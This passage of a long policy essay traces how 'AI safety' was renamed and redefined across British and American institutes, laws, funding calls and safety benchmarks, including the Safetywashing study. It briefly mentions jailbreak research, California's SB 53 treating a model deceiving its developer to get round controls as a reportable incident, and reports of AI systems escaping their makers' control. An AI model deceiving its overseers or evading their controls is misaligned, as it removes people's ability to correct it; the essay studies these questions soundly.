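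The AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", in a sentence that uses neither "safety" nor "security".

### How "AI safety" became partisan in the United States

American officials initially used "safety" more broadly than the British did. In a speech during the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Tech Policy Press interpreted this as a challenge to the summit's assumptions about whom AI safety should protect. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI covered biological weapons, civil rights and disruption to jobs.

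In March 2024, a committee that advises the White House held a panel on what AI safety should include. One attendee told Semafor that a wide definition would mix political subjects such as content moderation with less political ones such as biological weapons, and that conservatives could then come to see all AI safety as "woke AI".

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. He guessed that people working on bias were broadening every term for extinction prevention because they wanted to end that work. Mike Solana, an executive at the investment firm Founders Fund, also thought the confusion was deliberate, and said it benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Alondra Nelson replied that the broad meaning came first. She said academics and companies' trust and safety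 teams had begun the work, and the British were trying to narrow it.

Yudkowsky and Solana may have been right that some people had such motives, but they offered no evidence. A person could include biased lending in AI safety simply because it is harmful. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, suggested more modestly that people name the problem they were worried about, such as deepfakes. His suggestion did not depend on anyone's motives.

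In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared "AI safety" with "election integrity", which everybody supports but each side defines differently. Google's image generator had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and many conservatives took this as proof that companies were building their politics into AI. Elon Musk argued that an AI should never learn to say untrue things, even if the truth is politically incorrect. Musk and his allies saw danger in some of the guardrails that other companies considered safety measures. Axios pointed out that someone who fears censorship more than hate speech can reasonably call removing such guardrails "safety".

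Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a July 2025 order that stops the federal government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". This order also treats political bias in AI as a problem, but a different kind of problem from the one Biden's officials had described, and it does not use the word "safety".

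### The American institute's three names

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would still ensure that AI systems met national security standards, so he seems to have objected to the regulations rather than to security.

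The centre would still test models under voluntary agreements with their developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Other tasks concerned competition with foreign countries. The centre would compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

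Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and welcomed it as a sign of bipartisan support. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. They were emphasising different parts of the centre's duties. MacKenzie is right that the model testing continued, but helping American companies resist foreign rules is a different job from assessing their products. A centre that does both may find it awkward to publish bad news about an American model.

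Semafor had reported in 2024 that the institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Much of this was missing from the 2025 list, as Yudkowsky and Solana would presumably have wanted. But loss of control, the danger Yudkowsky cares about most, was missing too. The British government removed bias but kept loss of control, while the American statement named neither. Narrowing the definition therefore left more room for extinction risk in Britain but not in the United States.

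The centre got its third name after the government renamed the technology. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had complained at the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and "super" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

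The order defined super intelligence as whatever American law already defined as artificial intelligence, so the new term covered the same systems. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. An ordinary spam filter arguably qualifies. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean a machine that greatly outperforms people at almost everything, and officials who want to discuss such a machine will now need another word. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress.

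The order exempted old rules, contracts and grants. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department also left legal language and historical records unchanged when it applied the new term to its emails, speeches, websites and job titles. But a web page on NIST's AI work, which NIST published in June 2017 and edited the day after Trump signed the order, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). A historian who found the page by searching for that phrase and trusted its publication date could conclude that NIST was working on superintelligence in 2017.

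NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's mission in the same words as in 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI", which makes it a clear case of a new name without a new programme.

The centre changed in 2026 for other reasons. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. All of this happened before the centre got its third name. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials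 would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some interviewees feared the White House would soften the centre's findings to please technology companies, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. American critics argued in 2024 about which harms belonged to AI safety, and by November 2026 they were also arguing about whether the people who tested for those harms could report what they found.

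The centre still publishes technical guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring "SI-driven uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. It has also issued practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation. These seem closer to loss of control than anything on the 2025 list, so the centre's work may be widening again, though its name doesn't reflect that.

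Support for the centre is not strictly partisan. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would presumably make it harder for a future secretary to remake the centre by announcement.

### The international network

In November 2024, officials from Britain, the United States and several other members met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. By then the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, although others, such as Japan's and Canada's, had kept it.

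The new name emphasises the science of testing models, which was already most of the members' joint work. They had run joint tests since their first meeting, so the programme changed little. But replacing "safety" with "measurement" removed the purpose of the tests from the name. A government that wants safer models and one that mainly wants to know whether its models beat China's can both belong to a measurement network without agreeing on anything else.

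### Four official definitions and one model

An official can quickly rename an institute, and the name has no legal force. Definitions in laws and codes are harder to change and affect developers more directly. Four of them differ in which harms they include and what expectations they set for developers.

| Document | Status | Harm that counts | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | White House guidance, never binding | Harm from a system's intended or foreseeable use | Test the system before and during use, and allow independent evaluation |
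| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents |
| EU code for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act | "Systemic" risks, including mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Assess these risks and keep them at an acceptable level |

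Tech Policy Press pointed out in 2024 that a model could satisfy SB 1047 but not the Blueprint, or the reverse. Suppose a company spends $200 million training a general-purpose model, which hospitals use to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The company has tested the model thoroughly and found that it won't help anyone make a weapon or attack a power grid. But the model underrates chest pain in women, and every few weeks a patient dies in a waiting room.

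This model fails the Blueprint's first principle, that systems should be safe and effective for their intended use. SB 1047 would not have covered these deaths, because they are not mass casualties from a weapon, a cyberattack or a crime committed by an autonomous machine. They are not a catastrophic risk under SB 53 either, because the law requires more than 50 victims in a single incident and the model harms one patient at a time, even if the total eventually passes 50.

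The European code is less clear on this case. Missed heart attacks are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including those to public health, and might identify one if thousands of hospitals used the model. The AI Act's separate rules for emergency triage systems would be a more natural way to deal with the problem.

Now suppose the company corrects the error, but an outside researcher finds a simple way around the model's safeguards, and the model then gives expert help with making a dangerous virus. A hospital could still reasonably consider the triage system safe and effective, since no patient or nurse will ask it how to make a virus. SB 1047 would probably have required the company to withdraw the model. The European code would require it to reduce the risk to a level that is acceptable under the company's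 own criteria.

SB 53 would give the company in this example more freedom. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53 also covers models based on computing power, but it doesn't prohibit releasing a dangerous one. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. The company could therefore break the law by ignoring its own framework, but it might not break it just by releasing a model that others considered unsafe.

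More unusually, the law's list of "critical safety incidents" includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. The deception counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. People who work on alignment have worried about this behaviour for years, and California lawmakers made it a reportable safety incident without having to settle what "alignment" means.

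### A pledge and a subpoena

By autumn 2026, officials were starting to use the word "safety" again. The Associated Press reports that in September, after alarming accounts of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check compliance.

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France had left "safety" out of the name of its summit the year before. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United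 States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The organisers avoided the choice Kyle had made in 2025 by putting both "safety" and "security" in the title. But the phrase "where appropriate" leaves a more important choice to the signatories. A company that thinks safety means preventing biological attacks could refuse an outside test for discrimination and still keep its promise.

In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

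The agency is using its existing power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, so it does not need a new definition of AI safety. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A claim can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Deception therefore depends largely on what a company has told its customers. If the developer of the hospital model had advertised it as safe for emergency care, the error about chest pain might make that claim deceptive, even though the error falls far below California's threshold for catastrophe. A developer that had made no claims about medicine would be harder to accuse of deception over the same error.

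## Whether the name changes which research is funded

Funders define AI safety for researchers whenever they invite grant applications. If funders come to mean something different by "safety" or "alignment", some researchers could gain money and others could lose it, even though nobody decided that their questions matter less. Hodgson made a similar claim about the label "social Darwinism" but supported it mostly with anecdotes. We should be able to find better evidence for AI safety, because funders publish their calls for proposals.

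We need to test whether changing what "AI safety" or "alignment" means moves money between research questions that funders would otherwise have judged on their merits. This is a stronger claim than that funders' definitions matter, which is obviously true. A government that wants to prevent biological attacks will write a definition that includes them, but then its aim determines what it funds, and the definition only reflects that aim. The name has an effect of its own only if the same funder, with the same aims and information, would have chosen different projects under a different word.

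### What would count as evidence

A funder could test whether the name matters by labeling half the copies of each proposal "alignment research" and the other half "reliability research", then assigning the copies to reviewers at random. Any consistent difference in scores would be due to the label. No AI funder seems to have published such an experiment, so we have to compare what funders supported before and after a word changed.

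These comparisons are hard to interpret because other things change at the same time as the name. When chatbots can help someone make a weapon, research on preventing this becomes more valuable whatever people call it. New funders arrive with interests of their own. Governments change their priorities, and the officials who do so often choose the new name as well. Applicants may also put a fashionable name on research they were going to do anyway, as some materials scientists did with "nanotechnology", which changes the titles of funded projects but not the experiments.

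The most useful comparison would involve one funder that changed only its wording while its budget stayed steady. We would also want the rejected proposals, because a list of grants includes only the successful applicants.

### What the calls asked for

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, invited proposals on the safety of systems that learn from data. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for about 18 projects, up to $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder with close ties to effective altruism, contributed $5 million.

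NSF's idea of safety was close to the one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. NSF counted crashes and wrong predictions as safety problems, but also systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", as the cleaning robot does when it covers up a mess. Applicants had to state precisely what safety meant for their system and explain how they would check for it. NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked any of four labelled sections, including a "Safety Plan".

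NSF would not fund projects that made a system safer mainly by making it more accurate at standard tasks. It also excluded research on protecting systems from adversaries. For example, an engineer could apply to study how a self-driving car copes with unexpected fog, but not how vandals might fool the car with stickers on a road sign.

The distinction between safety and security may not have cost anyone funding here, although it appears to have. NSF already had a separate programme for cybersecurity, and it may not have wanted to fund the same research twice. An engineer rejected by one NSF programme and funded by another would have lost time but not funding.

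Two years later, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* announced about $40 million in grants over five months, for 21 research areas in five categories. Adversarial machine learning came first on the list, including "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Both calls were about safety, so that word alone can't explain why NSF excluded attacks and Open Philanthropy put them first. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* justifies the call on the grounds that many AI researchers expected human-level AI within a decade and that such systems might be misaligned. Tricking a model into misbehaving is one way to study how it might misbehave on its own.

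The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose the word "alignment" for the fund it launched in July 2025, five months after Peter Kyle took "safety" out of the institute's name. UK AISI typically offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. *The Alignment Project* asks how to design AI systems that do not attempt actions that threaten "our collective security", and how to stop systems that do attempt them. Stopping such systems is not alignment by Christiano's definition, because it works regardless of what the system is trying to do.

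*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* gave the fund's size as over £15 million. By the time UK AISI announced its first 60 grants, Microsoft, OpenAI and several others had joined, and the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. We would not expect this growth if dropping the word "safety" had reduced funding for this kind of research. But the growth doesn't show that the word "alignment" attracted the money, because it came from new partners, who may have had their own reasons for wanting the research.

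The contents of a funding call may influence applicants more than its title. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of its alignment questions concern "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. UK AISI was willing to fund projects outside its list and hoped to describe other areas in similar detail later, but a newcomer who needs an idea will probably take one from the list.

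In 2026 NSF returned to the subject with AI Forge, a programme it developed with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research. NSF's *AI Forge* describes the programme's purpose as AI for national security. The programme covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and adversarial robustness, roughly the topics NSF had excluded in 2023.

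So NSF left attacks out of a programme about safety and put them into a programme about security, as we would expect if the name mattered. But according to DARPA (2026), all three subjects come from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House ordered DARPA, NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work on them, before the programme existed. AI Forge is also weak evidence about grants, because its organisers have asked universities for information rather than applications, and DARPA hopes that AI companies will invest in the research.

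People outside the government use different terms for the same research. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the programme as a way to get "alignment research" into government and military use. The Federation of American Scientists asked the White House and NSF to make "AI assurance and security" a research priority. A researcher may have to learn which term each funder prefers, but that is easier than changing subjects.

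The researcher who removes bias from hiring software would have found it harder to get funding. She might have persuaded NSF in 2023, since it listed criminal justice and finance among the high-stakes uses it cared about, but she would have had to define fairness as a precise property that her system keeps when conditions change. Open Philanthropy was concerned with misaligned future systems, which would not have helped her much. To get money from the Alignment Project, she would have had to explain how biased hiring threatens collective security. These definitions affect her chances, but each funder seems to have chosen its definition because of what it wanted to fund. A wider name for the same programme would not have made her work more useful to the funder.

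### What NIST changed

The closest thing to a natural experiment began in March 2025. The US standards agency NIST ran the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that worked on ways to measure AI systems. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that in that month NIST sent members a revised agreement telling scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The previous agreement had encouraged them to work on discrimination by AI models.

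Public documents support the press report. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) listed 17 kinds of expertise that members could contribute. The list on NIST's web page for applicants, which was updated on October 20, 2026, has 11. NIST removed the three terms in the press report, along with trustworthy AI, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods. It added "security vulnerabilities" and kept the other ten, including governance, interpretability and economic analysis, but now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

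It is much harder to find out what happened to the research. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups. One restarts the old consortium's work on chemical and biological security, and another will develop tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. A third has "bias" in its name and aims to help intelligence analysts use language models. Its description mentions misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks, but not discrimination. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) lists the consortium's focus areas. Privacy and the authentication of digital content were already among its tasks in 2023, while energy and agriculture are new.

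NIST seems to have dropped research on discrimination when it dropped the word "fairness", but it kept some research on dangerous capabilities after dropping the word "safety". The administration's priorities explain this difference better than the change of wording does, because the administration objected to work on bias and wanted work on biological weapons. If the wording had determined which research continued, we would expect both subjects to have suffered.

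National security testing of AI even expanded. According to NIST, a testing taskforce that began under the old safety institute had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. By March 2026, the renamed institute's focus areas also included helping American AI spread at home and abroad (NIST, 2026).

We can't properly compare the consortium before and after its name changed. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* say that much of the previous work will continue, but also that activity would "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that little had been happening. Evidence about the new consortium may also be scarce, because NIST gives members one approved statement about their part in it, tells them to say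 nothing further in public, and reviews any opinion articles they want to publish.

Even complete records would not isolate the effect of the name, because other things changed too. Trump revoked Biden's AI policies in January 2025. Biometric Update reported that NIST was preparing to lay off 497 people and that the safety institute had lost its director. Fortune (2025) wrote that gutting the institute would fit the president's attitude but not that of his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had just praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing. NIST (2026) announced the consortium's new name and a revised research scope in the same sentence.

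The consortium also does not give out grants. Its members contribute their own expertise, data and models under cooperative research agreements, which allow a federal laboratory to provide staff and equipment but not money. The case that most resembles an experiment therefore shows that NIST stopped encouraging certain subjects, but it can't show money moving from one question to another. Losing that encouragement may still matter to a researcher who needs a government partner, but to find out we would need to know what the members did next.

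### How large is the field?

A definition could also affect funding by changing how neglected a subject appears. Effective altruists in particular like to support causes that few other people work on, so a low count of AI safety papers is an argument for more money, and the counts vary a great deal.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review included 383 papers, while Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442, nearly 17 times as many. Most of this gap comes from screening. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found 2,783 papers and kept only about one in seven. Roytburg and Miller's total is only 2.3 times that initial 2,783. Roytburg and Miller included research on ethics, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not search for by name, and also covered papers from 2024 and 2025.

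A funder who thinks AI safety means preventing extinction would count far fewer papers. The papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the smallest of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight groups, which had at most 47 papers if each paper belongs to only one group. But this certainly undercounts research on existential risk, because their review left out online forums. A funder could use these two studies to argue that the field has dozens of papers or thousands, depending on the definition.

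Funding totals have the same problem. Searching the calls described above for "safe" or "safety" in the title would find NSF's $20 million and Open Philanthropy's $40 million, but miss the British Alignment Project's £27 million. A search for "alignment" would find only that £27 million. Adding up the funders' reported totals would probably also count Open Philanthropy's $5 million gift to NSF twice, once as the gift and again in the grants NSF made with it.

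### Does a broad name bring in more money?

NSF's 2023 programme is an example of how a broad name can help. NSF described the first $10.9 million in awards in terms of "user safety", while Open Philanthropy listed its contribution under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The two funders probably had different dangers in mind, but they could run one programme because both called the subject safety.

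This could be a good bargain for a funder that cares mainly about catastrophes. Open Philanthropy paid $5 million towards a $20 million programme. If it considered more than a quarter of the resulting research useful, it got more useful research than it would have by spending the $5 million directly. This assumes that its own grants would have bought as much research per dollar, and that NSF would not have funded the useful projects anyway. If NSF would have, Open Philanthropy's money mostly paid for the other projects.

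A broad call can also bring in new people. UK AISI invited applicants who were "just beginning to explore" its questions, and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The subject had been obscure a decade earlier. But the offer of up to £1 million may have attracted many of the applicants, and we don't know how many would have applied if the fund had been called something else.

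The case against a broad name is that it dilutes the field. Suppose a foundation sets aside $10 million for AI safety because it is worried about losing control of advanced systems. If its staff accept a definition that also covers chatbots' effects on mood, and they divide the money evenly between the two topics, research on control gets $5 million, even though nobody decided that it deserves less. The name has then changed which research is funded, but only because the budget is fixed and the staff follow the definition instead of the foundation's purpose. Staff who kept that purpose in mind could accept both kinds of application and still give most of the money to research on control.

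Funders have tried to prevent dilution. NSF's rule against projects that only improve accuracy would exclude ordinary engineering presented as safety research, if reviewers can recognise it. Another UK AISI fund offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right criterion, but applicants have an obvious reason to claim that their work meets it.

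NSF publishes descriptions of its awards, so a researcher could test for dilution in the NSF programme by removing the word "safety" from the descriptions and asking specialists in catastrophic risk which projects they would have funded. If the specialists chose fewer than a quarter, the broad name served Open Philanthropy poorly. This test would not show what happened to the unsuccessful applicants, but it would provide better evidence than the titles of programmes.

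### How much the evidence supports

Trump's order of September 2026 comes closest to changing only the name, since it replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but kept the legal definition. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, looked at an Energy Department announcement of awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science". Half of the 12 projects listed still used the term "AI", including a "Multi-agent AI Expert" for reasoning about what lies underground. The department evidently did not require scientists to rename their projects to get funding.

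It is too early to conclude much from this, since the department may have chosen the projects before Trump signed the order. The pressure to use the new term is also considerable. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how, while every flight in the country was grounded, the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter for saying "AI". Applicants may well start writing "SI" in their proposals. If they then propose the same experiments and win the same grants, the new name will have changed the wording of the proposals but not which research is funded.

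Definitions do decide who can apply for particular grants. But none of these cases shows that a funder would have chosen different projects if it had kept its aims and changed only its vocabulary. Fairness researchers have the strongest case that they lost support when a word disappeared, but the officials who withdrew that support objected to the research as well as the word. The name alone could easily have a small effect that leaves no trace in public documents, because funders seldom publish rejected proposals or reviewers' comments on them.

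## How work called safety research is judged

A researcher who wins a grant still has to persuade other people that the work made AI safer. Those people often judge it by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that companies also use to advertise new models. If a safety benchmark mainly measures something else, work can get credit for safety that it doesn't deserve. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) set out to measure how often this could happen. The title refers to gains in capability passing for gains in safety, which Ren and colleagues think need not be deliberate. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, so they were criticising their own field.

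### Comparing safety with capability

Ren and colleagues first summarised each model's general ability as a single number. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the twelve benchmarks that spreads the models out most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the resulting score works much like an overall average. This score captured 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models.

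If all twelve benchmarks had equal weight, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would have a capability score of about 3.5. Llama-3 70B Instruct, one of the larger models, scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then tested the models on a range of safety benchmarks, scored so that a higher number always meant safer. For each benchmark, they calculated Spearman's correlation between the safety and capability scores, which compares how the two scores rank the models. It is 100 per cent if the rankings are the same, −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

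Here is an example with five invented models:

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 80 | 55 |
| B | 2 | 65 | 60 |
| C | 1 | 70 | 40 |
| D | −2 | 50 | 90 |
| E | −5 | 30 | 50 |

To get the correlation, we square the difference between each model's two ranks and add up the squares. With five models, we then multiply the total by 6, divide by 120 and subtract the result from 1. On the truthfulness test only B and C swap places, so the total is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90 per cent. On the jailbreak test the rank differences are 2, 0, 2, 3 and 1, so the total is 18 and the correlation is only 10 per cent.

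A company that trained a larger model could therefore expect a better truthfulness score without working on truthfulness, but not a better jailbreak score.

Ren and colleagues decided what counted as a high correlation by looking at tests that people already regard as similar. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. The ordinary AI benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. They also compared the safety scores with the computing used to train each model, and mostly found the same pattern.

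### Which benchmarks rose with capability

These are some of the results for chat models:

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for experiments on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
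| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general capability. They compared this to what psychologists call the jangle fallacy, the belief that two things must differ because they have different names. A chat model's "truthfulness" score on TruthfulQA, for example, largely measured accuracy.

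Their clearest case concerns calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model gives 60 per cent confidence for every answer and gets 60 per cent of them right. It is perfectly calibrated. A second model gives 100 per cent confidence every time but is right only 90 per cent of the time, so it is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.24 and the second scores 0.10. The second model gets the better score because it is more accurate, even though it is worse calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1 per cent.

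Some terms had also changed meaning. Ren and colleagues say that researchers increasingly used "scalable oversight" for training methods that give feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, and for improving models' mathematics, rather than for supervising superhuman systems.

These results don't match most people's idea of what is central to the field and what is marginal. The three bias benchmarks that Ren and colleagues chose for their main analysis had low correlations with capability, so work on biased hiring software could pass their test easily, but alignment, measured by what raters prefer, failed it. Ren and colleagues also called alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. That goes further than their evidence, because they tested benchmarks of human preference, not the motives that concerned Christiano.

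A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random scores would have almost no correlation either. A strongly negative correlation also needs careful interpretation. A model that knows no biology does very well on WMDP, but this tells us little about how its developer would handle a model that knows a lot. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP fairly resistant to safetywashing only because a company can't improve its score by making its model more capable.

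### Can a more capable model be safer?

A medical chatbot that recommends fewer dangerous doses will harm fewer patients, even if it improved only because it learned more medicine. It has become safer for that use by the engineering definition of safety, and a high correlation between safety and capability doesn't refute this.

Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but they argue that if a problem disappears as models improve, safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. This is sensible advice about what to work on, but it doesn't show that the improvement makes people no safer. They also argue that the same improvement can make a model more useful to someone building a weapon, so the total risk may not fall. They are right about this too, but it means we have to weigh one danger against another, and a correlation with capability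 isn't enough to do that.

Comparing different models is also a poor way to judge a method tried on one model. Suppose a researcher retrains model C in the example, leaves its capability unchanged, and raises its truthfulness score from 70 to 85. That is real progress, even though the test has a 90 per cent correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues know that researchers can hold the model constant in this way, but they think people soon stop doing so. BBQ, a benchmark for bias, includes some questions with clear answers only for comparison with ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported scores on the clear questions as a safety result.

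They propose defining AI safety as research goals that are "empirically separable" from general improvements in capability. This definition depends on results across many models, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini's depends on what a project aims to do. The chatbot project would count as safety research under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition but might not under this one.

Under Ren and colleagues' definition, research can also stop being safety research after it is published. ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs that image classifiers found hard. Ren and colleagues think such benchmarks may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 scores on ImageNet-A had a 97.9 per cent correlation with ordinary accuracy. The models had changed by then, though the photographs and the meaning of "safety" had not.

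The percentages in the 2024 study describe older models, such as Llama-3 and Mistral 7B. Developers have since changed both how they train models and how large they make them, so the study's method is easier to reuse than its percentages.

### What the label does in peer review

Ren and colleagues think research by safety teams or famous safety researchers often counts as safety research by default, even if it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capability paper. They also suspect that companies report flattering benchmarks for publicity and that academics call their work safety research to please funders. Ren and colleagues know the field and their suggestions are plausible, but they don't support them with counts of papers or with referees' reports.

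Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about the opposite mistake, where a paper isn't counted as safety research because it doesn't mention catastrophe. Both mistakes could happen, and in each case the referee would be judging the paper by its authors' names or its framing instead of its experiments.

GPQA is a set of very hard science questions. Its creators wrote that its difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on GPQA had a 77.7 per cent correlation with capability, and they treat GPQA as a capability benchmark. But its creators' description may still be fair, because an oversight experiment could test whether a person who can't answer the questions can get the truth from a model that can. Hard questions are useful for that, whatever a model's own score on them measures. The description becomes misleading only if someone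 presents a higher score as progress in oversight.

Like a funder, a conference could test whether referees reward the label by having them review versions of each abstract with and without the word "safety". Comparing papers in a safety topic area with other papers would be easier but less informative.

### Three judgements from autumn 2026

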